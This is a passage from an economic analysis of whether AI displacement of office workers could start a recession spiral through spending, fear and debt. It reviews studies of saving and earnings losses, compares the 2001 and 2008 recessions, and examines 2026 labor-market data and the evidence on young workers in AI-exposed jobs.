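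People who keep their jobs can cut spending too. *Dissecting Saving Dynamics* (Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer, 2019) tries to explain the US saving rate (the share of after-tax income that households do not spend) from 1966 to 2011 using household wealth, the availability of credit, and how much unemployment people expected. The paper estimates those expectations from a long-running University of Michigan survey.

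In their model, workers want a cushion of savings in case they lose their jobs. When the risk rises, they want a bigger cushion, so they save a lot at first to build it up and somewhat less once they have it. The fear of job loss therefore reduces spending most at the start.

The saving rate rose by 2.6 percentage points from 2006–2007 to 2009–2010. Carroll and colleagues attribute about half of the rise to lost wealth, just over a quarter to fear of unemployment, and the rest to tighter credit. They think this understates the effect of fear, because fear may also have lowered share and house prices and made banks more cautious.

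In simpler regressions, a 1-point increase in expected unemployment raises the saving rate by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The effect is smaller in the full model, where fear accounts for about 0.7 points of extra saving at a time when unemployment rose by nearly 5 points. That is roughly 0.15 points of saving for each point of unemployment. Even this is a large sum of money, because the saving rate applies to the income of the entire country.

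*Job uncertainty and deep recessions* (Ravn and Sterk, 2017) models how this fear could feed on itself. Workers who worry about their jobs buy less, firms advertise fewer openings, and unemployed people take longer to find work, which gives everyone else more reason to worry. In an earlier version of the paper (Sterk and Ravn, 2013), the effect is small if most people who lose their jobs find new ones quickly. If some workers' skills do not match the available jobs, the model in that version can produce a rise in unemployment as large as that of the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

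Reproducing a recession does not prove that fear caused it, and Carroll and colleagues' estimate suggests that fear played a smaller role. But the condition about long unemployment matters for AI, because a laid-off accountant who expects another accounting job within a month will frighten her friends much less than one who faces a long search because she has to change occupations.

### How much a lost job costs

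Displaced workers often earn less for many years after finding new work. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) tracked Pennsylvania workers' quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986. It compared people who kept their jobs throughout with people who had spent at least six years with an employer and left when it closed or shrank by at least 30 percent.

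In the late 1970s, workers who would be displaced at the end of 1981 earned about $2,800 a year less than the comparison group. By 1986 the gap was $8,000, so displacement had cost them about $5,200 a year, or 24 percent of their former pay. Across all displaced workers in the study, the average loss after five years was about 25 percent. Their pay had started to fall before they left, as struggling firms cut overtime or laid people off temporarily.

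Jacobson and colleagues excluded the quarter of displaced workers who never reappeared in the state's pay records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others had probably stayed unemployed. Including them would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points. But the study also compared displaced workers with people who kept their jobs through a severe recession, and because that group was unusually fortunate, the comparison makes the losses from displacement look larger.

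Laid-off workers in Connecticut recovered more of their lost pay. According to *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, mass layoffs there reduced their pay by more than 30 percent at first but by no more than 15 percent after six years.

Workers lose much more income if they are laid off when the economy is weak. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employers. Men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former pay over the next 20 years, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years. These figures discount later losses by 5 percent a year.

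For a worker on $100,000, that is a loss of $140,000 in good times and $280,000 in a deep slump. If she could save and borrow at 5 percent interest and spread the loss evenly over 20 years, she would have to cut her spending by about $11,000 a year in the first case and $22,000 in the second. This suggests another loop, in which a slump makes each job loss cost workers more, and workers who understand this cut their spending further. Displacing a million people at once could also do much more harm than displacing the same number over several good years. However, part of the difference in losses may come from the kinds of workers who lose their jobs in recessions.

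Davis and von Wachter calculate that US employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and many, perhaps most, of the people who lose jobs suffer little financial harm. At that pace, 1.5 million layoffs occur in little more than two weeks. The danger from 1.5 million AI displacements would come more from workers' difficulty finding similar work than from the number of layoffs.

The Pennsylvania results may not apply to white-collar workers. Three-quarters of the displaced workers in that study came from manufacturing, and those from heavily unionized industries lost the most. An office worker's skills may be useful to many more employers, but that advantage disappears if AI does the same work everywhere.

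### Whether slumps speed up automation

Jaimovich and Siu found that jobs vulnerable to automation disappeared mostly around recessions, but they did not show why. Factories and building sites employ many people in routine jobs and lose orders in every recession. Some factories also moved abroad. It is harder to explain why so many of the jobs never came back.

The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 developed countries and found that, outside the United States, industries with more routine work did not regain jobs more slowly than others after recent recessions. Other rich countries bought the same machines, so it is hard to attribute the slow return of American jobs to technology alone.

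Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied the same question using job advertisements. After the Great Recession, employers in harder-hit US cities raised their requirements for education, experience and computer skills more than employers elsewhere, and invested more in information technology. The requirements were still higher years later, when applicants had become scarcer and employers had less room to be choosy, which favors the view that firms had reorganized their work. But the advertisements cannot show how many extra jobs firms cut, because a firm that asks for a better-qualified bookkeeper is still hiring a bookkeeper.

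AI could make the link between slumps and automation stronger than it was with machinery, because a company short of cash can rent AI by the month, while a robot requires a large upfront investment. NPR also describes how price competition between AI companies could cause a bust and speed up automation at the same time. Investors in the AI companies would lose money, but the companies' customers would get a cheaper replacement for workers just as sales were falling.

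The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence for the loops involving debt or fear. It makes a burst of automation during the next recession plausible, but it can't be used to quantify that burst.

### Why the 2001 recession stayed mild

The 2001 recession is the closest recent precedent for a slump that starts in technology companies and offices. Investors had put too much money into internet and telecom companies, share prices collapsed, and businesses cut spending on equipment. Many programmers and other office workers lost their jobs, but the losses did not spread as they did after 2007.

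| | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|
| What fell first | Technology shares and business investment | House prices |
| Rise in the share of workers laid off per quarter | 0.85 points | 2.08 points |
| Peak unemployment | 6.3% in 2003 | 10% in 2009 |
| Household credit | No sustained tightening | First sustained tightening since the 1970s |
| The Fed's interest rate | Cut from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001 | Near zero by the end of 2008 |

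The layoff figures are Davis and von Wachter's, and the comparison of credit conditions comes from Carroll and colleagues.

Debt is the main reason for the difference. NPR points out that borrowing played a smaller part in the dot-com boom, so its collapse did not cause a general financial crisis. If a shareholder who hasn't borrowed takes a loss, only she loses money, but when a homeowner can't repay a mortgage, the lender loses money too and may then refuse to lend to others.

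Households also seem to cut spending less when they lose money on shares than when they lose it on houses. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, cites Fed staff estimates that people cut spending by 1.18 cents for each dollar lost on shares and 5.15 cents for each dollar lost on housing. Rich people own most shares and can absorb the loss, while a house is often a middle-class family's main asset and what it borrows against. But the survey of older Americans found the opposite, with 3.3 cents for financial wealth and 1 cent for housing, so this part of the explanation is less certain.

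The Fed's ability to cut rates also mattered. Lower rates in 2001 supported house building and car sales while business investment fell. After 2008, the Fed reached zero and could not cut further, which is the problem in Fornaro and Wolf's model. But the 2001 cuts also encouraged a housing boom that helped build up the debts behind the next crisis.

So a technology bust and many lost office jobs are not enough to cause a deep recession, as long as households can still borrow and the central bank can still cut interest rates. That is reassuring about AI, with two reservations. First, companies in 2001 cut staff because they had run out of money, and many of those jobs returned in some form when business recovered, whereas AI would remove the need for the job. Second, the 2001 recession was mild for output but not for workers, since the number of jobs kept falling until 2003.

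Today's AI boom also relies more on debt. According to NPR, AI-related companies are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers and energy, and 42 of them produced about two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2024. If the borrowers could not repay, lenders would take losses that they largely escaped in 2001. But companies owe this debt, not millions of homeowners, so an AI bust would probably be between the two recessions in severity unless displaced workers also stopped paying their mortgages.

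### Whether the top tenth accounts for half of spending

People who expect an AI spiral often argue that high earners are especially important to the economy. They usually cite the claim that the top tenth of Americans by income does nearly half of all consumer spending. Mark Zandi of the research firm Moody's Analytics estimated the share at 49.2 percent for the second quarter of 2025, as Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported.

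Moody's estimate is almost certainly too high. The firm uses data on wealth to estimate how much each income group saves, then assumes that the group spends the rest of its income. It does not observe what people buy. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), Moody's lowered its estimate to 45.8 percent after changing how it accounted for taxes. Zandi said he "wouldn't die on the hill" of 45 percent but would defend the claim that the share has risen.

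| Estimate of the top tenth's share | Method |
|---|---|
| 49.2% (mid-2025), original | Income minus estimated saving |
| 45.8% (2025), revised for taxes | Same |
| About 40%, stable for 25 years | Pantheon Macroeconomics, for the "wealthiest households" |
| 25.7% (2023) | Government prototype combining survey and national accounts |
| 22.9% (2024) | Government survey of households |

The Pantheon estimate comes from Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026), and the prototype comes from Horwich's *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (2026).

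The survey errs in the other direction. It captures less than 60 percent of the spending in the national accounts, and the richest people are the most reluctant to talk about their finances. The government prototype corrects for missing kinds of spending, such as employer-paid health insurance, but still depends on the survey to divide spending between rich and poor.

Income data help narrow the range. The economist Antoine Levy, cited by Advisor Perspectives, noted that most estimates give the top tenth 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and benefits. If the true figure is 37 percent and Americans as a whole save 5 percent of their income, the top tenth could do 45.8 percent of the spending only if it spent about 118 percent of its income while everyone else saved 18 percent. That is very hard to believe, since richer people usually save more. Beacon Economics, a consulting firm, makes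 the same objection to Moody's estimate that the top *fifth* does nearly 60 percent of spending.

Some wealthy people spend more than their income by selling or borrowing against shares, so the top tenth's income share is not a strict upper limit on its share of spending. The top tenth probably accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of spending, which is still at least two and a half times the average per household.

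The dispute also matters less for AI than it first appears, because most office workers are not in the top tenth. That tenth starts at a household income of about $250,000 a year, according to *America’s consumer economy is hostage to its top earners* (Lake, 2025), so a worker on $100,000 would need a very well-paid partner to reach it. Couples who earn $100,000 each are in the top fifth, which starts at about $175,000 by Moody's figures. The New York Fed (2026) found that households above $125,000, which include these couples, have driven growth in retail spending since 2023.

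### What high earners do when they lose pay

Mian and colleagues found that for each dollar of lost housing wealth, people in zip codes with average incomes above $200,000 cut spending a third as much as people in zip codes with average incomes below $35,000. But heavy mortgage debt tripled the spending cut per dollar lost, so a well-paid couple who have just bought an expensive house may behave more like a poorer family. The study compared incomes and debts separately, so it doesn't show how people with both high pay and high debt respond.

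High earners' spending also depends more on how their investments perform. Hoham and Yang (2025), in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, simulated shocks about as large as those in the mild recessions of 1991 and 2001. When unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent for a year, total consumption barely fell, partly because unemployed people received benefits. When the return on assets dropped from 4 percent to zero, consumption fell much more. In the simulations, today's economy was slightly less sensitive to job losses and slightly more sensitive to falling asset prices than that of 1998, when the top fifth did a smaller share of the spending.

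Layoffs among high earners may therefore reduce total spending less than the Citrini memo projects, as long as AI keeps share prices high. A market crash at the same time would be more serious. However, the simulation covers an ordinary rise in unemployment, and AI layoffs could reduce spending more. Unemployment benefits replace a much smaller share of a high salary, and a programmer who expects to earn less permanently has more reason to cut back than one who expects to be rehired.

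Savings can delay cuts in spending. Suppose a worker earning $100,000 loses her job, replaces half of her lost pay, and cuts her spending by $25,000 a year. Ignoring taxes, she must take the other $25,000 from savings. If she has $25,000 in the bank, that lasts a year, after which she must cut spending by another $25,000 unless she has found better-paid work. If she hasn't, her MPC rises from 0.5 in the first year to 1 in the second. Early measurements could therefore greatly understate how much displaced high earners eventually cut their spending.

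Laid-off workers with savings do delay cutting their spending, as the memo also assumes, but their colleagues who still have jobs may cut back sooner. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people who fear unemployment immediately start saving more, and Davis and von Wachter found that workers quickly become more worried when the economic outlook worsens. Total spending could therefore start to fall before the laid-off workers have cut back much.

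### What 1.5 million or 10 million displaced workers would do to spending

Suppose AI displaces 1.5 million workers who earn $100,000 each. They lose $150 billion of pay and make up half of it, which leaves a loss of $75 billion. With an MPC of 0.5, they spend $37.5 billion less in a year. For 10 million workers, about a tenth of white-collar employment as Anthropic's model defines it, spending falls by $250 billion. A feedback strength of 0.5 doubles these drops in spending, to $75 billion and $500 billion.

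These assumptions mean that each displaced worker cuts spending by $25,000 a year, which is probably too much for the first year. In the 2009 survey of older Americans, people who became unemployed cut their spending by 10 percent, or $8,000 for a household that spends $80,000. Spreading the losses that Davis and von Wachter measured over 20 years gave $11,000 to $22,000. The assumption that workers make up only half of their lost pay is also somewhat pessimistic, since the average loss in the first year after layoffs in Pennsylvania and Connecticut was around 30 percent.

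The mild case below uses a 30 percent loss of pay and an MPC of 0.3. The harsh case keeps the 50 percent loss and raises the MPC to 0.9, close to what it would be once savings had run out. The feedback strengths of 0.3 and 0.62 come from the examples in earlier sections, not from measurements of past recessions. The percentages are shares of annual US GDP, assumed to be roughly $32 trillion.

| | Mild | Original | Harsh |
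|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay made up | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| MPC | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Spending cut per displaced worker | $9,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| Feedback strength | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 million workers, first round | $13.5 billion (0.04%) | $37.5 billion (0.12%) | $67.5 billion (0.21%) |
| 1.5 million workers, all rounds | $19 billion (0.06%) | $75 billion (0.23%) | $178 billion (0.56%) |
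| 10 million workers, first round | $90 billion (0.28%) | $250 billion (0.78%) | $450 billion (1.4%) |
| 10 million workers, all rounds | $129 billion (0.40%) | $500 billion (1.6%) | $1,184 billion (3.7%) |

Displacing 1.5 million workers would not cause a recession through cuts in their own spending in any of these cases, since even the harsh total is about a quarter of a normal year's growth. With 10 million workers displaced, the mild total would be hard to notice, but the harsh one would be nearly as large as the 4 percent fall in US output during the Great Recession.

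All these figures are gross losses. They leave out spending by the companies, shareholders and customers who gain when AI does the work more cheaply, and any response by the Fed or Congress. They also leave out the effects of fear and falling house prices, which could matter more than the displaced workers' own cutbacks.

If all 1.5 million displaced workers stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.9 percentage points. If the saving rate rose by 0.15 to 0.2 points for each point of unemployment, households, which have about $24 trillion of after-tax income, would spend roughly $32 to $42 billion less. That is about as much as the displaced workers cut in the original case. If the saving rate rose by 0.6 points for each point of unemployment, the top of Carroll and colleagues' range, households would spend about $126 billion less.

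A fall in house prices would reduce spending on a similar scale to mass displacement. If American homes are worth about $50 trillion, a 10 percent decline would erase $5 trillion. Mian and colleagues estimate that households cut spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $250 to $350 billion. That is at least as much as the first-round loss from 10 million displaced workers in the original case. The estimate may be too high for today because it comes from a period of unusually heavy mortgage debt and already includes some local job losses. But the calculation suggests that 1.5 million displaced workers could contribute to a serious recession if their missed payments and forced sales pulled down house prices well beyond their own neighborhoods.

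## Labor-market and spending data from 2023 to 2026

The 1.5 million displaced workers in the last calculation match a recent estimate of the number of white-collar jobs missing from the US economy. Yet unemployment is low and fell during 2026. If AI has already done much damage, it must be in hiring, which the unemployment rate measures poorly.

### How unemployment can fall while hiring is weak

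Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4. Among graduates aged 25 and over, it was 2.4 percent, half a point lower than a year earlier. If office workers had been laid off in large numbers, the graduate rate should have risen.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
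| Unemployment rate, graduates 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Unemployed people | 7.78 million | 6.87 million |
| People with jobs | 163.76 million | 163.64 million |
| People neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |
| Labor-force participation | 62.5% | 61.8% |

Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But employment still grew slowly from September to November, when employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month.

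The number of people with jobs also fell slightly over the year, so unemployment dropped only because the labor force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank. If participation had stayed at 62.5 percent and the additional people in the labor force had all been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 5 percent.

The smaller labor force has more obvious explanations than AI. The population is aging, so more people retire each year, and lower immigration reduces the number of working-age people. The participation rate has barely changed since January, which means most of the drop came around the turn of the year. The bureau usually adopts new population estimates around then without revising its older figures, so part of the drop may come from the new estimates.

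The number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million. It would have risen if AI had driven many people to give up looking for work. Only 328,000 people had recently stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available for them.

Weak hiring need not raise unemployment if layoffs are also rare. Let *s* be the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *h* the share of unemployed people who find work. Unemployment then settles at

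*s*/(*s* + *h*).

In a hypothetical labor market where 1 percent of workers become unemployed each month and 24 percent of unemployed people find jobs, the unemployment rate settles at 4 percent. If both rates fall by a quarter, to 0.75 and 18 percent, unemployment is still 4 percent, but the average job search takes 5.6 months instead of 4.2. The US labor market has moved in this direction. Apricitas' *The 'No Hire' Economy* reports that hiring has fallen to its 2013 level, while layoffs have only risen slowly toward their pre-pandemic average. In November 2026, 28 percent of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

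When companies hire fewer people, many of those who miss out stay in a job they wanted to leave, take a worse one, or go back to school instead of becoming unemployed. The Canadian bank RBC points out that if a company keeps its number of junior staff flat while older workers retire, the change doesn't appear in jobless claims or job-loss statistics.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

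The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US produced the estimate in November by extending the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment and comparing it with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if the trend had continued. Of the 1.5 million difference, about 700,000 are jobs that have disappeared since April 2023, and the rest are jobs that were expected from the trend but never added.

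RAISE US has an interest in this subject. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The result depends heavily on which years set the growth path. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, found a gap twice as large. It used only the years 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9 percent a year. The longer period used for the other estimate includes the Great Recession. Levanon's industries also appear to cover more jobs, about 34.5 million, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

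Slightly slower growth would remove much of Levanon's gap:

| Assumed growth per year since 2019 | Missing jobs in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.9% (Levanon) | 3.0 million |
| 1.5% | 2.1 million |
| 1.0% | 1.0 million |
| 0.5% | almost none |

Growth could well have slowed even without AI, because the working-age population is growing more slowly than before. Levanon's industries also include temporary employment agencies, which supply warehouse staff as well as office workers.

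### AI and the other explanations for the gap

White-collar employment peaked in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT. The main white-collar industries added 49,000 jobs a month in the decade before that and lost 19,000 a month afterward. Few companies could have reorganized around AI in five months, so something else probably started the decline. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) suggests that employers realized they had hired too many people during the pandemic, streamlined their work, and in some cases cut costs in anticipation of what AI would do.

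Levanon rejects over-hiring as the main cause. The information industry, which is closest to the technology companies that hired heavily, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap he measures. By his measure, white-collar employment had just returned to its trend in late 2022, so there was no excess to correct.

That argument is weaker when employment is compared with the path from the November report. If that path rises by more than about 0.7 percent a year, white-collar employment was above it in April 2023. Companies would then have had some over-hiring to undo, but undoing it should have brought employment back only to the path, not 1.5 million jobs below it.

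Levanon also argues that a temporary disturbance would have faded, while the gap between employment and its trend keeps widening. This is evidence against a one-time correction, but it doesn't rule out a lasting slowdown unrelated to AI. When employment is flat and the trend rises by 1.9 percent a year, the gap grows by more than 600,000 jobs every year, whatever the cause.

High interest rates are another possible explanation, but they hurt construction most, and AI can do little construction work. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. However, its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected banks or consulting firms.

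Output in the main white-collar industries kept growing while their employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), so weak demand does not explain the job losses. Output per worker has risen quickly since 2022, and Levanon, in *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, sees this as a lasting change. We would expect such a rise if AI were replacing workers, but also if managers had found that they needed fewer people.

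AI probably explains part of the 1.5 million gap, and more of it since 2024 than before. Nobody has measured AI's share, which could be small.

### What payroll records show about young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could speed up.

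Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore fell 19 percent relative to the others, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The difference comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to hand over whole tasks, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it for help. That pattern is hard to explain with interest rates or remote work. The results change little when technology firms and computer jobs are left out.

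But the true effect could be much smaller than 19 percent. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. AI may affect graduates' jobs because those jobs depend on textbook knowledge, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic damaged that generation's education, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

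The most exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose by 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30, so only 17 points of the fall go beyond reversing that rise. With stricter controls for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

The most serious doubt is whether the ADP sample represents the country, since it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

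Another comparison using government data gives a larger effect. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young workers' employment in exposed and other jobs, then subtracts the same difference for older workers. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell about an eighth behind in a national survey. The number of young workers in those jobs hardly changed, but other groups grew. This is still bad news for graduates looking for a first job, but it is different from a shrinking profession.

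Even the ADP figures imply only a small loss for the whole economy. Employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 2 percent while total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. These workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so if their employment had also grown by 6 percent, the sample would contain less than 1 percent more jobs, most of them low-paid.

### Why other studies find almost no effect

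Anthropic compared the quarter of workers whose tasks people most often automate with Claude with the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appear in its records. Since late 2022, unemployment has changed almost identically in the two groups. The method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would reveal a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent. In a July 2026 update, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, again found that exposed workers had not fared worse relative to the other group, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

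These results are compatible with the payroll study. Anthropic also found that the rate at which young people start exposed jobs has fallen by 14 percent since 2022, though this is barely statistically significant. Both studies are consistent with companies keeping their current workers and hiring fewer new ones.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) added graduates who want a job but are not searching to those who are officially unemployed. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but even the broader measure showed no significant increase in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. Young graduates therefore seem to be finding jobs or other things to do, though neither measure shows whether the jobs are the kind they studied for.

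Young graduates' problems may also have less to do with AI than with weak hiring across the economy. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* favors this explanation and notes that only about one in ten young graduates works in technology. Weak hiring hurts new graduates most because they don't already have jobs.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It detected no change in employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in occupations where people use Claude more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found fewer young workers and little change in base pay.

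Apollo's results are hard to attribute to AI. The effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, and absent among top earners, even though people use Claude heavily for well-paid office work. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises after the pandemic, so a return to normal could produce the same pattern. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost pay at only $28 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP.

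Nearly all of these studies compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they could miss part of a spiral. If laid-off accountants stopped eating out and waiters lost their jobs as a result, employment would fall in both groups, and the comparison would understate the damage. Anthropic acknowledges that its method would not attribute a parallel rise in unemployment in both groups to AI. The studies can show whether displacement has begun, but only data on the whole economy or on particular places can show whether it is spreading to other workers.

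### What layoff announcements can show

Companies increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs, as Block did in February. These announcements are evidence of what companies want investors to believe, and a firm with disappointing sales would rather blame AI than weak demand. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, even claimed that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. He invests in AI companies and has his own reasons to play down their effect on jobs, but companies do have the incentive he describes.

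Layoff announcements also describe plans, which companies may carry out over several years or in other countries, and they leave out new hires. Companies make no announcement when they leave a junior position unfilled. Totals of announced layoffs can therefore overstate the number of jobs lost to layoffs and miss those lost to reduced hiring.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million people who had been jobless for less than five weeks in November 2026, 623,000 fewer than a year earlier. If AI layoffs were already numerous, that number would have risen. A company's announcement of AI layoffs is more convincing when its sales are growing, it doesn't hire for the same work elsewhere, and its staff numbers stay lower a year later.

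Surveys of workers have similar problems. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in summer 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent reported an AI-related promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of all employed people would be about 5 million, but that estimate would rest on fewer than 40 respondents. Workers also often don't know why they lost a job, and people whom a company never hired cannot know whether AI was the reason.

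### Whether the economy is short of demand

In late 2026, the U.S. economy showed few of the usual signs of weak demand, which are shorter hours, rising unemployment, slowing inflation, and investors expecting interest rate cuts. The number of people working part time because they could not find full-time work fell by 384,000 in November, and the average workweek stayed the same. Inflation was about 3.7 percent. Economists still expected the Fed to raise interest rates even after the weak payroll figure, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

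Inflation alone is weak evidence of strong demand, because tariffs or scarce computer chips can raise prices even when demand is weak. But inflation combined with falling unemployment makes a general shortage of demand unlikely. One economist quoted by Rainey argued that companies could not create many more jobs because few people were left to hire.

Household incomes look weaker. Hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November, less than prices. Payrolls grew by about half a percent, so if average hours did not change, American workers' total pay rose by about 3.5 percent, slightly less than prices. Spending can still grow if people save less or live partly on investments, but it then depends more on share prices and on the well-off households that have driven recent growth in retail spending. Consumer spending surged in the third quarter of 2025, when GDP grew at an annual rate of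 4.3 percent despite weak hiring (Fortune, 2025).

AI investment also supports demand. Rainey credits it with helping manufacturing, which added 13,000 jobs in November and has added 117,000 since December 2025. These gains are closer to Anthropic's scenarios, in which demand for physical work rises, than to the Citrini memo.

In February, Citadel Securities estimated AI investment at $650 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP. Its contribution to growth is smaller, because only the increase from one year to the next adds to growth, and imported equipment does not count. If AI investment rises by $200 billion and half of the increase goes to imports, it adds $100 billion to GDP, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth. If investment stays at that record level the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it drops back, it subtracts the same 0.3 points.

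That $100 billion is more than the $67.5 billion that 1.5 million displaced workers would cut from their spending in the first round of the harsh case, so the AI boom could easily hide the effect of the displacement it causes. Even without a boom, an effect of at most 0.2 percent of GDP would be hard to find in national data. The lack of a demand shortage in 2026 is good evidence that no spiral is under way, but it is of little help in estimating how strong the feedback would be if AI displaced 10 million people.

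Missing hires also feed the spending loop less than the same number of layoffs would. A laid-off manager has to cut her spending and may miss mortgage payments. A graduate who earns $35,000 in a shop instead of $60,000 in an office spends less than he would have, but he never had the higher salary or a mortgage that depended on it. Total spending grows more slowly without anyone necessarily cutting back. Missing hires can still feed the fear loop, because long job searches can frighten employed people even when layoffs are rare.

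### Readings that would show the loop starting

| Indicator | Late 2026 | What would be worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment among graduates 25 and over | 2.4%, down over the year | A rise of a point or more while other workers' rate stays flat |
| People jobless for under five weeks | 1.9 million, down over the year | A lasting increase, led by office workers |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No gap like that of the young (June) | The same decline that young workers have had |
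| Restaurant, hotel and leisure jobs | Down 31,000 in November | Larger losses in cities with many exposed office workers |
| Inflation and interest rates | 3.7%, with a rate increase expected | Falling inflation and expected rate cuts while unemployment rises |

Experienced workers are especially important because they have higher salaries and are more likely to have mortgages. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month, so a change in their employment should be visible fairly soon. Weekly jobless claims, online job postings and surveys of companies' hiring plans are faster still. Berger (2026) follows all of these in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* and thought in September that the labor market was regaining momentum.

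Jobs in local services would provide the most specific evidence of spreading losses. The spending loop would produce a drop like November's in leisure and hospitality, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not regard a one-month change of that size as meaningful. A comparison between cities would be much more convincing. If restaurants in cities with many office workers exposed to AI cut jobs while similar restaurants elsewhere did not, a national slowdown could not easily explain the difference. Mian and colleagues used the same logic to show how falling house prices caused job losses after 2006.

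The data in the table don't show whether fear or debt has begun to change how households behave. The main sign of fear would be a saving rate that rises while unemployment is still low. One extra percentage point of saving would remove about $240 billion a year from spending, several times what 1.5 million displaced workers would cut in the original case. The main sign of debt strain would be missed mortgage payments by people with excellent credit records, especially in cities with many technology and finance workers. National delinquency rates would probably rise too late to give warning, because well-paid workers can keep up payments from savings for months.

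The order of events would help distinguish this loop from a collapse in AI investment. If displacement causes the downturn, office jobs should disappear first while corporate profits hold up, and local services should weaken later. If investors lose faith in AI, share prices and data center construction should fall first, and builders and chip factories should be among the first to cut jobs.

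## Evaluations of relief programs: what could slow the loop

Losses tend to spread less when other income replaces more of displaced workers' pay. In the first section's example, the feedback strength *f* was 0.3 when a household got back $400 of its $1,000 in lost pay. It would have been 0.2 if the household had gotten back $600. Governments can also slow the loop by getting people back to work sooner or by giving firms a reason not to lay them off. Economists have evaluated all three kinds of program, but mostly for workers who earned much less than programmers do.

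### Unemployment benefits and the pandemic supplements

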